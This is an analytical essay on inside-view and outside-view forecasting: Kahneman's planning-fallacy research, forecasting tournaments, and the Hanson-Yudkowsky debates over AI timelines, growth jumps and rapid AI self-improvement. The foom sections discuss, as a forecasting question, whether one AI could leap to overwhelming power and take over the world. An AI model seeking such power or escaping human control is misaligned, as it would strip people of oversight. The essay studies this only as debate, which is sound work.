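# Inside-view reasoning and distrust of reference classes in rationalist forecasting of AI

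## What the inside view and the outside view are

The inside view and the outside view are two ways of making a forecast. Someone who takes the inside view predicts a case from an idea of how it works and from its own details, such as the steps of the plan, the people on the job, and the likely snags. Someone who takes the outside view ignores those details, collects a group of similar past cases, and predicts that the new case will turn out roughly as they did. Forecasters call the group a reference class, and the frequency of an outcome within it a base rate. GreaterWrong's *Inside/Outside View*, a reference page written by users of the forum LessWrong, gives an example. A person who can do a fifth of a project each day expects, on the inside view, to need five days. If the same person finished every earlier project just before its deadline, and this deadline is thirty days away, they would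 expect, on the outside view, to need thirty.

Psychologists drew the distinction to explain why projects run late. Few people dispute their advice to check how similar past projects went, but applying that advice to forecasts about artificial intelligence is more contentious. Much of the argument has taken place in the rationalist community, a loose network of writers and readers who want to reason better. It formed in the late 2000s around two blogs, Overcoming Bias, run by the economist Robin Hanson, and LessWrong, founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist. Yudkowsky's several hundred essays from those years, the Sequences, became the community's common reading. Rationalists spend a lot of time on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to do roughly all the intellectual work that people do. They call a forecast of when AGI will arrive a timeline, and the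 passage from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI takeoff. Takeoff is "fast" or "hard" if it takes days to months and "slow" or "soft" if it takes years. Many rationalists accept the outside view for predicting when homework will be finished but reject it for timelines and takeoff.

### A textbook that took eight years

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes the experience that led to the distinction between the inside and outside views. In the 1970s he put together a team in Israel to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. After a year of Friday meetings, the team had an outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

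Then he turned to Seymour Fox, a dean at the Hebrew University and the team's expert on curricula, and asked how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he couldn't think of any of the rest that took less than seven years or more than ten. He rated this team slightly below average. Minutes earlier, Fox had written down a guess as optimistic as everyone else's. He had known the other teams' record but hadn't connected it to his forecast.

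The team debated this for a few minutes and carried on as before. The book took eight years, by which time the Ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used it.

Kahneman says the team's estimates were wrong because it extrapolated from the chapters it had already written, which were the easy ones and were written when commitment was at its peak. Nobody could have listed in advance the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic trouble that delayed the work. Each such event is unlikely, but many are possible. If twenty independent mishaps could each delay a project, and each has a 5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The durations of past projects already include such delays, so a forecaster who uses them allows for causes that nobody on the team can name.

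Kahneman uses the term "baseline prediction" for what you would predict about a case if you knew only its category, or reference class. You then adjust that prediction for the particulars of the case. If all you know about a woman is that she lives in New York City, you guess the average height of women there. If you then learn that her son is the starting center of his high-school basketball team, you guess higher.

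The anecdote is weak evidence by itself. Fox was speaking from memory about teams he happened to know, and Kahneman calls the near-perfect match between the forecast and the outcome a fluke that should not count as evidence for the method.

Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), a paper on risk taking in organizations, contains an early printed use of both terms. It argues that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They take the inside view, which "anchors predictions on plans and scenarios" and leads to overly optimistic forecasts. The outside view instead anchors predictions on the statistics of comparable cases. Accounts differ on who coined the terms. Kahneman credits himself and Amos Tversky, while Lovallo, in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*, credits himself and Kahneman. People have since applied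 "outside view" to so many other kinds of reasoning that one rationalist proposed in 2021 to stop using the phrase. Kahneman and Lovallo also expected resistance to the method, conceding in a passage later highlighted by a commenter on Overcoming Bias that deliberately neglecting what makes a problem unique "can appear irresponsible."

### Essays and Christmas presents

What happened to the textbook team is an example of the planning fallacy, a term Kahneman and Tversky introduced in 1979. It is the confident belief that one's own project will go to plan, held by someone who knows that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, had an interviewer phone 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honors thesis. The interviewer asked when they expected to hand it in, and when they would do so if everything went as well,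 or as poorly, as it possibly could. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days, with a best case of 27.4 and a worst case of 48.6, but they took 55.5. Fewer than a third handed in their thesis by the date they had predicted, and fewer than half by their worst-case date. The averages understate the delay because they exclude four students who had still handed in nothing two semesters later.

The same psychologists then tried smaller and more familiar tasks, and the students again finished later than they had predicted.

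| Task | Predicted (days) | Actual (days) | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honors thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| School task planned for the coming week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37.1% |
| Personal task planned for the coming week | 5.0 | 9.2 | 42.5% |
| School project planned for the next two weeks | 6.0 | 7.1 | 43.6% |
| One-hour computer assignment | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29.3% |

The students meant their predictions and weren't just being polite to the experimenters. For the school tasks in the second row, they said they were 74 percent certain of finishing on time, twice the actual rate.

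Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to speak every thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. On average, 71 percent of a student's thoughts were about how the work would go, and 1 percent were about trouble with earlier work. Students could remember that trouble when asked, but they tended to blame it on temporary causes specific to the occasion, more so than when they explained a friend's lateness. The psychologists give the example of an academic who blames an unproductive weekend on visiting in-laws, and so expects to get everything done on a weekend when the in-laws are away.

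In the most informative experiment, Buehler and colleagues tried to make students take the outside view. They gave 123 students the one-hour computer assignment, with a deadline of one week for half of them and two weeks for the rest. Some first recalled when they had finished similar assignments, typically about a day before the deadline, and were told to keep this in mind. This had almost no effect, and they predicted 5.3 days but took 6.3. Others also had to work out the date on which they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and write a plausible story of how that could happen. These students predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0. The optimism was gone, and students were now as likely to guess too late as too early, but individual forecasts were no more accurate. The typical error was 1.9 days, against 1.8 among unprompted students.

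Yudkowsky (2007), in *Planning Fallacy*, one of the Sequences, describes two more results from the same psychologists' later work. In one study, people who described exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected on average to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, asked only to name a date, expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, so detailed planning changed the forecast but not the finishing date. In the other study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before. When asked when they had finished similar essays in the past, they said one day before the deadline.

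A student's record predicts well here partly because it covers dozens of essays, so one strange semester barely shifts the average. Whatever made the essays late last year, such as other courses, illness or procrastination, is still around this year. Plans also err in a known direction, so moving the planned date back a bit makes predictions more accurate on average. Still, thesis students who predicted longer times did take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between prediction and outcome. Their estimates put them in nearly the right order but were too low overall, and past cases supply a better estimate of the overall level.

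Planners have also used a formal version of the outside view, called reference class forecasting, on major projects. In its simplest form, if similar projects took ten years on average, the forecast is ten years. Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher at Oxford, built a database of major projects, and Collins reports in *The outside view* that planners have used it to adjust cost estimates for Edinburgh's tram and London's Crossrail. Roger Buehler writes in a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that the method has improved the accuracy of forecasts for large construction projects.

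### Which past cases?

Fox's teams were an easy comparison because they had the same kind of job and had been at the same stage. Usually a case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the difficulty of choosing among them is called the reference class problem. The investment writer Michael Mauboussin, whose advice Farnam Street summarizes, recommends a class broad enough to give significant statistics and narrow enough to be useful. He says choosing one is as much art as science, and is trickier for problems that few people have faced.

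A student who gets the computer assignment a year later, with two weeks to do it, could base her forecast on her own past short assignments. Students in the experiment reported finishing theirs 1.3 days before the deadline on average, so if she is like them, she would forecast day 12.7. She could instead use the students who did this same assignment with the same two weeks, who finished after 9.1 days on average. Both reference classes consist of real, similar past cases, and the definition of the outside view doesn't favor either. Her own record reflects her habits but covers other tasks, while the other students' record covers this task but reflects other people's habits. A record of people with her habits doing this assignment would be better, but there may be few such people or none.

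The choice of reference class matters because the wrong one can produce a worse forecast than the plan does. Students with the two-week deadline predicted 7.9 days, which was 1.2 days too optimistic. If they had relied only on their own past assignments, they would have been about 3.6 days too pessimistic, a problem Buehler and colleagues themselves point out. In a companion study, people who predicted when *other* students would finish made more use of past experience and overestimated the time.

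In an April 2023 interview, excerpted on the blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman discussed how to choose a reference class. To predict how a director's new film will do, you could look at the director's earlier films or at films of the same genre, and he said there isn't a single answer. His advice, which he credited to Flyvbjerg, was to pick more than one class and look at the statistics of all of them. If they agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, "you need to do some more thinking."

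That is sensible, but it doesn't resolve the hard case. The extra thinking has to be about which past cases resemble the new one in the ways that matter, and nobody can judge that without some idea of how the new case works. Choosing a reference class therefore takes some inside-view reasoning. Disputes about AI have tended to get stuck at this point, with each side holding on to its favorite class, which Yudkowsky came to call "reference class tennis."

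### Forecasting tournaments

Students and builders mostly predict their own work. For events in the wider world, the best evidence comes from a series of forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed, and the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which the project randomly assigned its volunteers to a short training course or no training before they made forecasts. The course, which took no more than an hour, taught people to look for comparison classes and base rates, average several estimates, use statistical models where they exist, and watch for common biases.

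Each year the volunteers could choose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. The researchers graded the answers with Brier scores, which add up the squared gaps between the probability stated for each possible outcome and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent for an event that occurs scores (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18, while a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.5. Volunteers who took the course in probabilistic reasoning beat the untrained in all four years, by 10, 12, 6 and 7 percent, a modest gain for very little effort. In the second year, when the difference was largest, they averaged 0.34 against 0.39 for the untrained.

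It is harder to say how much of the course's effect was due to the outside view, because the course taught everything together. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked a box for the principle behind each forecast. Of the ten principles, comparison classes were associated with the best scores, 0.17 against 0.49 for the forecasts that untrained volunteers explained, on a scale that corrects for how hard each question was. But the forecasters decided when to tick the box, so comparison classes may have made them more accurate, or accurate forecasters may have been more inclined to use comparison classes.

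In the project's first year, a separate group took a course on scenarios, which taught them to find the main causal drivers, challenge their assumptions, and think through the best and worst cases. This is close to training in a disciplined form of the inside view, and it improved scores by 11 percent, about as much as the 10 percent from the course on probability. The project merged the two courses the next year, so nobody repeated the comparison.

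Chang and colleagues take their findings as support for the outside view even where skeptics call an event unique, such as Greece leaving the eurozone in 2014. That is a fair objection to ignoring base rates merely because an event has no exact precedent. But the time horizons were short. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the questions generally concerned geopolitical events more than a month and less than a year ahead, and the organizers excluded long shots by choosing questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10 and 90 percent. The students' tasks took days or weeks. Nobody in these experiments tried to forecast an unprecedented event decades away, and it's hard to see how anyone could have graded the attempt. A single event yields no average error, and there is no earlier batch of similar forecasts to show whether people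 tend to guess too early or too late.

Rationalists eagerly applied the outside view to everyday life. In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson described a 1,500-piece jigsaw puzzle that several times nearly convinced him that many pieces were missing. He overruled himself because so many missing pieces seemed unlikely, and in the end only one was missing. A commenter claimed great success at fantasy baseball from watching as little baseball as possible and reading only box scores and injury reports, but added that the strategy probably didn't generalize. Yudkowsky was blunter in his essay. He wrote that if you ask how long similar projects took, without considering anything special about yours, you will get an answer that sounds hideously long, and he told readers, "This answer is true. Deal with it."

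Yudkowsky wrote that the method works "if you're doing something broadly similar to a reference class of previous projects." He thought it wouldn't help with messes on the scale of Denver's airport, which opened 16 months late, although Flyvbjerg built his database for projects of about that size. By the following summer, Yudkowsky was arguing with Hanson over what could count as "broadly similar."

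## Hanson and Yudkowsky on the next jump in growth, 2005 to 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky had already had a version of this argument in October 2005 on extropy-chat, a mailing list for people interested in radical future technology. It began when Hanson passed on a summary of the psychologists' work in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005). He asked whether futurists overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation will come about instead of checking how long similar innovations took.

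Yudkowsky (2005), replying under the same title, thought the method couldn't work for AI because no past situation was similar enough. He said an outside view needs data that are nearly "independent and identically distributed," meaning repeated draws from one source, like flips of the same coin. He considered anything looser an analogy, and thought people tend to choose analogies after deciding on the answer. "There *is* no outside view of when AI will arrive," he wrote, and anyone who tried to put a number on the date was "just... plain... screwed."

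Hanson answered that the psychologists had never asked for data that clean. He proposed using as a reference class all the events that somebody had predicted while insisting that nothing like them had ever happened. Counting how many came true and how long they took, he argued, would give a rough estimate for AI even to someone who knew nothing else about it.

Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had made up the class of unprecedented predictions with a fair idea of what he would find in it. Hanson could as easily have used predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names, like his own, end in N. Nobody keeps a list of unprecedented predictions, so whoever compiled one would remember mostly hits or mostly flops, depending on the case they wanted to make. For Kahneman's textbook team, by contrast, other curriculum teams were obviously the right comparison. Yudkowsky refused to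 define an "obvious" class any further, since people would only use the definition to argue for their own classes.

Hanson held that you can do statistics on any set of cases, and that even a crude outside view usually beats the inside view, much as simple linear formulas often beat expert judgment. But the comparisons behind that claim mostly involve judgments that people make repeatedly, and Yudkowsky said that this repetition was missing. Neither man collected any cases, so the exchange didn't settle whether Hanson's class was usable. Yudkowsky also didn't claim that the inside view could predict when AI would arrive. A month later, in a thread on *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), he agreed that forecasting from imagined scenarios is prone to bias.

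Both men recommended the outside view to readers of Overcoming Bias in 2007, Yudkowsky in "Planning Fallacy" and Hanson in "Beware the Inside View." Hanson suggested that most, perhaps all, ways of overcoming bias come down to letting an outside view overrule an inside one. Yudkowsky had already rejected the method for AI two years earlier, so he did not adopt it first and then make an exception when it gave an unwelcome answer about AI.

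### Hanson's growth modes

In June 2008 Hanson published *Outside View of Singularity*, the kind of forecast that Yudkowsky had ruled out. He complained that nearly everyone who wrote about a future "singularity" imagined the details of how it would happen. He used the word for a sudden, lasting jump in the growth rate, and counted perhaps four so far, which brought animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Judging by these, he thought the world was perhaps overdue for another jump and would be substantially overdue in a century. After the next jump, the economy would double every week to month.

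The numbers go back to *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000). Hanson started from the economic historian Brad DeLong's estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce in a year. Income per head barely changed for most of history, so DeLong could work out production from population. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones, giving him 54 data points over two million years, and fitted exponential curves, which double at regular intervals. He called each curve a growth mode, and his preferred fit had three. Before them he placed the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years.

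| Mode | Doubling time | Number of doublings | Speed-up over the mode before | Next doubling time if that speed-up repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | about 16 | – | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 | 152 times | 15 days |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 | 246 times | 9 days |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 9.2 by 2000 | 144 times | 16 days |

The last column is industry's doubling time of 6.3 years (about 2,300 days) divided by each past speed-up. The results all fall between 9 and 16 days, which Hanson called "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate." The 6.3 years is itself a projection. The economy was actually doubling about every fifteen years, and Hanson explained that the slow change from farming to industry was still only about halfway through.

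Hanson also used past growth modes to date the next jump. If industry lasted for as many doublings as farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976. If it lasted for as many as hunting did, the date was 1996, and if it lasted for as many as animal brains did, the date was 2072.

Hanson thought it hard to take seriously a world economy that doubles every two weeks without some account of how it could happen, and he gave one in a 2004 essay that Finney (2004) reposted to extropy-chat. About 70 percent of world income pays for human labor, and the number of workers can't grow faster than people have children. Machines that could do almost everything people do would remove that limit. Hanson expected them to come from scanning human brains and simulating them in detail on computers, probably within half a century, because writing software that capable could take centuries at the current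 pace. Growth would look ordinary until quite late. If it was 6 percent in 2040, it might be 8 percent in 2042, 50 percent in 2044 and 500 percent in 2046.

Hal Finney, who reposted the essay, asked how it fit with another in which Hanson had argued that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as widely useful as the computer. Finney's question was about mechanisms, as was the one Hanson was answering when he wrote about labor. Hanson got the size and date of the jump from the outside view, but he needed an inside view to make anyone believe the forecast.

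In the 2008 post, Hanson also argued that the first to adopt a new growth mode gain on everyone else, but by less with each jump. He reasoned that fewer generations now pass during each doubling, so a lead of a given number of doublings gives the leaders less time to outbreed others. People can also copy good ideas now, whereas in the past people without them could only be displaced. And economies depend on each other, which is why Britain's industrial revolution soon enriched the rest of Western Europe. He concluded that the next jump would produce only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world." He also predicted that people would find reasons to treat AI as an exception, as they had with the dot-com economy.

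### How much depends on the list of modes

With only three speed-ups to extrapolate from, dropping one could change the forecast. Animal brains are the obvious one to drop, since Hanson says their growth isn't directly comparable with growth in world product. Dropping them leaves the next mode's doubling time at 9 to 16 days. But the only forecast date still in the future came from brains, and without it the jump is thirty to fifty years overdue.

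Removing farming has the opposite effect. The economy then goes straight from hunting to industry, with growth speeding up about 35,600 times, and another speed-up of that size would make it double every hour and a half. This forecast is not credible, and farming does show up in the population record. But the result shows how much the "one to two weeks" estimate depends on recognizing exactly these breaks in history.

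We can also test whether the older modes would have predicted industry. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by the speed-ups of 152 and 246 gives four to six years for industry. This is close to the 6.3 years in Hanson's fit but much shorter than the fifteen years economists measured.

Hanson's forecast depends on the choice of formula as much as on the list of growth modes. His preferred fit lets modes overlap gradually, using an extra number for each transition. He also tried adding up four exponential curves, which fit almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7. That version needs an extra mode with a 58-year doubling time between farming and industry, which Hanson found hard to interpret. It splits the industrial revolution into two smaller speed-ups, of about 15 and 4 times, so the next doubling time could be anywhere from under three weeks to four years.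 Removing the 58-year mode and keeping the other figures the same lowers the upper end from four years to about three months. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), Hanson had first given a range of one month to four years. His later estimate was more precise because he used his preferred formula. In the abstract of the paper, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time in days.

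The best-known version also contains a slip. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in June 2008, Hanson said that the last two jumps had multiplied growth by 60 and 250, and that an economy doubling every fifteen years would soon double every week to month. Dividing fifteen years by 250 gives three weeks, and dividing it by 60 gives thirteen. A range of roughly a week to a month requires a starting doubling time of 6.3 years, a pace the economy hadn't reached. The article also opened with Hanson saying he expected a break larger than the agricultural or industrial revolutions. He wrote on his blog that this was too bold, and that his last draft had said only that such a break "may" come.

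Others read the same history as one long acceleration without separate modes. Hanson tested one such curve, which rises to infinity in 2004, and its average error was 10 percent. *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, defends the accelerating curve as a reasonable but ambiguous fit. It also treats Hanson's extrapolation as a fair best guess if the modes follow a regular pattern, but finds no strong reason why they should. On either reading, the long record gives some support to the idea that growth can jump, but much less to a particular date or speed.

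### Where the outside view applies

Yudkowsky answered at once with *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), a dialogue between Plato and an invented skeptic, Phaecrinon. Plato argues that since waking comes out of sleep, life must come out of death, and so our souls go on existing in Hades. When Phaecrinon says that death isn't much like sleep, Plato accuses him of making excuses, like a software manager who swears that this project is different. Phaecrinon speaks for Yudkowsky, and his case runs roughly like this:

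1. The outside view earned its reputation on tasks such as writing textbooks and Christmas shopping, which people have done many times and where much the same causes produce every case.
2. It isn't always the better method. The engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the Moon had no earlier landings to consult. Very few arrangements of metal and fuel will get there, so they must have worked out the right one from how the parts behave.
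3. An analogy gets weaker the further you stretch it. If you have watched many people sleep, you can guess how long the next person will sleep, but you should be less sure about a cat and much less sure about death.
4. If several classes look equally natural, the method probably isn't working. A candle burns out and doesn't relight itself in the morning, so why compare death to sleep and not to a candle?
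5. Two people who each find their own class self-evident can't settle the matter. If they argue about what goes on inside the thing, they at least disagree about something they can test.
6. For something new and poorly understood, then, you should reason from whatever you know of its workings and draw a conclusion only when the evidence is extremely lopsided. Sometimes you won't be able to draw one.

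Plato says we trust engineers' calculations because engineers have a record of getting them right, so we use the outside view to decide when to rely on the inside view. Nobody forecasting AI in 2008 had a record like that. Plato ends the dialogue by saying that people may find it easier to argue about mechanisms and still agree on something foolish, when either of two conflicting outside views would have been more reliable. Phaecrinon does not reply. His complaint about rival reference classes, which Yudkowsky turned into the phrase "reference class tennis" in 2010, is about how arguments go and doesn't show that thinking about mechanisms gives more accurate forecasts. A doubling time is also easier to check than most claims about how a machine that doesn't exist yet would work.

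In *Parsing The Parable* (2008), Hanson complained about having to interpret a "Jesus-like parable." He said he had never claimed that his outside view was the only one or that it beat every inside view, and that the two are usually about equally valuable. He accepted that uncertainty makes outside views less useful, since any statistical comparison requires choosing the cases, variables and model, and people disagree more about those choices when they know less. But he argued that uncertainty hurts inside views in the same way, because anyone modeling the causes of AI progress has to guess a range for every unknown quantity and decide which few factors matter. He saw no general rule that inside views become more useful by comparison as uncertainty grows, and he asked for an inside analysis that others could review, especially on whether one AI could take over.

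This is Hanson's best point in the exchange. Phaecrinon concedes most of it, saying that inside views of strange new things are far more uncertain than outside views of Christmas shopping. He claims only that the evidence is sometimes lopsided enough to overcome that uncertainty. The dialogue contains no example from AI.

Readers' comments were mixed. One compared Hanson's argument to forecasting the next Miss World winner's shoe size because the last four winners had ever smaller shoes. Another, Peter de Blanc, used Bayes' theorem, by which the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D is proportional to P(H) × P(D | H). He said the outside view stops at the base rate, P(H), and ignores the data. Kahneman's version avoids this problem by adjusting the baseline for the particulars. It is harder to answer de Blanc's further point that you can count a given fact as part of the class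 or as part of the data, and that each choice gives a different base rate. A third reader thought that "how powerful can AI be?" called for an inside view and "how far will one small team get?" for an outside view, and that the answer to the second was "very little."

### The weak inside view

The argument resumed in November 2008 as a long series of blog posts about whether an AI could rapidly improve itself, an event the participants called "foom." *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts as a book. Yudkowsky's early post "The Weak Inside View" grew out of a conversation in Oxford, where Hanson had suggested checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fit past growth curves. This surprised Yudkowsky, who had never thought that his theory should produce numbers.

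Yudkowsky sorted forecasting problems into three kinds. If each part behaves predictably, as in a Moon rocket or a computer chip, you can calculate a result that nobody has seen before, which he called the strong inside view. If the problem comes from "a barrel of causally similar problems" and people tend to be too hopeful, you should use the record of past cases. If something is new and the underlying causes have changed, past cases don't settle the question either, because people get stuck arguing over which ones count. You can then only picture the process and draw loose, qualitative conclusions where the evidence points strongly one way. For example, you might conclude that things should speed up, but not that the doubling time will halve. He admitted that he had to some extent come up with this scheme after reaching his conclusion.

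Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's Law, the steady doubling of computing power every year and a half or two. In 2008 he was happy for people to extend the graph to 2015, but he objected to extending it past the arrival of superintelligence, as the futurist Ray Kurzweil did. Human engineers produce the trend, and its pace depends partly on how fast they think. If minds that ran a million times faster took over the design work and computing power still doubled every eighteen months, each doubling would take them the equivalent of 1.5 million years. Yudkowsky said he would be "downright indignant" if superintelligence made slower progress than human engineers. He was objecting to the change in what drives the trend, not to the length of the extrapolation. House prices had also risen for a long time and then fallen without any great change in their causes, so he thought a trend was even less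 safe when its causes were about to change.

That argument is persuasive about the direction of change, but it counts more against Kurzweil than against Hanson, who also expected growth to speed up enormously. Against Hanson, Yudkowsky could only ask why the earlier jumps had happened, whether the same causes were still at work, and how surprised Hanson would be if the series broke. Hanson put the chance of a break at between a quarter and a half. He called this one or two bits of surprise, about as surprising as getting heads on one coin flip or on two in a row.

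Readers objected on several grounds. One said that computers already did much of the work of designing new chips, and that each generation was harder to design than the last, so keeping the old pace took more and more machine intelligence. The reader added that people who had predicted a departure from the graph in either direction had been wrong, and that he or she would stick with it. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know how to resolve such a disagreement.

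Another reader complained that predictions without dates can't be refuted. Someone who predicts that people will upload their minds to computers, but doesn't say when, can reach 2060 with no uploads in sight and maintain that it just hasn't happened yet. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a problem but said it didn't enable him to produce numbers, and asked whether he should pretend to know when AI would start improving itself. He could have given a wide range of dates without pretending to know more than he did. Another commenter pointed out that you would plan very differently for self-improving AI next year than for self-improving AI in 2100, and Yudkowsky believed that lives were at stake. Anyone who acts on the danger is working from some rough distribution over dates, and stating it lets other people check it.

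### The debate over sudden self-improvement

By this stage Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and that it would matter more than almost anything before it. Hanson thought they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

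Hanson argued from cases. He asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. He thought the closest historical example was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became much more productive than anyone else, even at making tools. Hanson explained that a tool needs thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones. He doubted that a small team's AI would succeed where Engelbart had failed.

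Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart differed in kind from the two real takeovers he saw in the past, the first life and the human brain. He thought the difference was how quickly a thing's output feeds back into the thing itself, and a better mouse does little to improve the brain that designs the next mouse. He studied history for causes, while Hanson used it to estimate growth rates. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he agreed that farming was a watershed, but mainly because settled trade led to debt records and so to writing. He doubted that a population a hundred times larger had done a hundred times as much useful thinking.

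Yudkowsky's favorite example was the first molecule that could copy itself. For nine billion years stars had formed without passing anything on to later stars, and no extrapolation of that record would have predicted birds. Predicting them would have required a causal model of copying with errors. But he admitted that he probably wouldn't have guessed the outcome either, and might have expected the copies to fill their tidal pool and stop. So the example shows that extrapolating trends can miss the largest changes, but not that causal models would predict them.

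Hanson also listed features that determine how far one competitor pulls ahead of the rest, such as whether quality depends on a few crucial choices, whether knowledge leaks, and whether firms need each other's products. Yudkowsky accepted all of these and added some of his own, including the feedback he thought Engelbart's tools had lacked. This was the most useful part of the debate, because they had stopped arguing over which past event AI resembled and were discussing features that people could look for.

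### What had come true by late 2026

Hanson made more claims that can be checked. In his preferred fit, the industrial mode overtakes the older one in 2020. The growth rate at that point should be the average of the two modes' rates, about 5.7 percent a year, or a doubling every 12.5 years. Actual growth was much slower. *Phase transitions and AGI*, an essay on the forecasting site Metaculus, gives a doubling time of about twenty years, or 3.5 percent growth a year. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, growth over the last half-century has also fallen far short of the trend expected by those who see one long acceleration.

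The jump hasn't come. The dates of 1976 and 1996 had passed before the debate began, and 2072 is a long way off. Slow growth today isn't strong evidence against a jump either, because the Metaculus essay finds that past jumps came with less than half a doubling time of warning, which would now be under ten years. One reader of *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post by Hanson, thought "within a century or so" wasn't much of a prediction, since most people who had heard it would be dead by the time it came true. In that post Hanson proposed testing the model on the past. The model implies that farming emerged gradually, and he cited excavations of a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan that suggested it did. That evidence supports his description of past jumps but has little bearing on whether there will be another. His deadline has also moved, from about seventy years in 2004 to "sometime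 in the next few centuries," as quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a LessWrong post.

Both men were wrong about the kind of AI that would come first. Yudkowsky leaned toward direct coding and Hanson toward brain emulation, which he thought would take two to six decades. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the strongest systems of 2026 are neural networks that learn their abilities from enormous amounts of data instead of having them coded by hand. Hanson's guess that software might need centuries looks especially bad. He had taken an outside view, relying on the apparent rate of progress and the opinions of older AI researchers. In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he still put AI at least a century away. Yudkowsky refused to name a date, so he didn't predict the timing any better, but he was right that the rate of past progress was a poor guide.

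No AI has leapt from obscurity to world power, and several companies now build systems of similar strength, which is closer to what Hanson expected. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that few people still think an overnight leap is plausible, because experiments and training runs take time, although a leap could unfold over months. AI already does a growing share of the work of improving AI, so the process they argued about may be just beginning. If the leap never happens, that will only slightly favor Hanson. Someone who gave it a 1 percent chance would have assigned 99 percent to the actual outcome, and someone who gave it 10 percent would have assigned 90, a ratio of 1.1 to one. If the leap does happen, the ratio will be ten to one in Yudkowsky's favor.

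## The dispute over failed prophecies and "reference class tennis", 2010 to 2012

Hanson had used the outside view to forecast the largest jump in economic growth in history. In January 2010, a little over a year after his debate with Yudkowsky, a LessWrong user called taw used the same method to forecast that nothing like it would happen.

taw had already made a very strong claim for the method in a discussion of when to trust mainstream scientists over their critics. There, taw (2009), in *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, estimated that even a fairly bad reference class is far more reliable than the best inside view anyone can realistically expect. The January post applied this to beliefs that were common on LessWrong and rare elsewhere. Its argument about AI runs like this:

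1. The outside view is the more reliable method. It can be hard to find the right reference class, but even a rough one beats guessing from the details of the case.
2. Where the details are good enough to give the right answer, the outside view usually comes close to it too, so you lose little by relying on it.
3. Many people have believed that a new world was coming, good or evil, and 0 percent of those beliefs have come true.
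4. The singularity, which here means the arrival of superhuman AI that transforms the world, is a belief of this kind.
5. So the singularity is very unlikely, however good the arguments for it sound.

taw made the same argument about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Many other things have promised eternal life, and none of them has delivered it. taw offered readers three ways to respond. They could accept the conclusion, find a convincing class in which superhuman AI is likely, or describe situations in which the outside view fails spectacularly and some other method doesn't.

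### The record of failed prophecies

Several readers attacked the third step, saying that new worlds had come with farming, the Industrial Revolution and perhaps the internet. But taw was counting beliefs rather than events, to see how often prophets are right, so these examples matter to that count only if somebody saw the change coming. One reader thought that the industrialists who got rich understood quite well that an old way of life was ending. Even if nobody predicted these changes, they show that the world sometimes changes completely.

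Others offered rival classes. Yudkowsky put taw's skepticism in the class of "beliefs the future will be just like the past," which he said also had a success rate of zero, and added "PONG." Another reader objected that someone can doubt the singularity without believing that everything will stay the same. For cryonics, readers suggested two classes. One was techniques that revive people who would once have counted as dead, such as CPR and heart transplants. The other was technical projects on poorly understood systems, which include most medical research and have poor but not tiny odds of success. The prospects for cryonics ranged from hopeless to promising, depending on the class.

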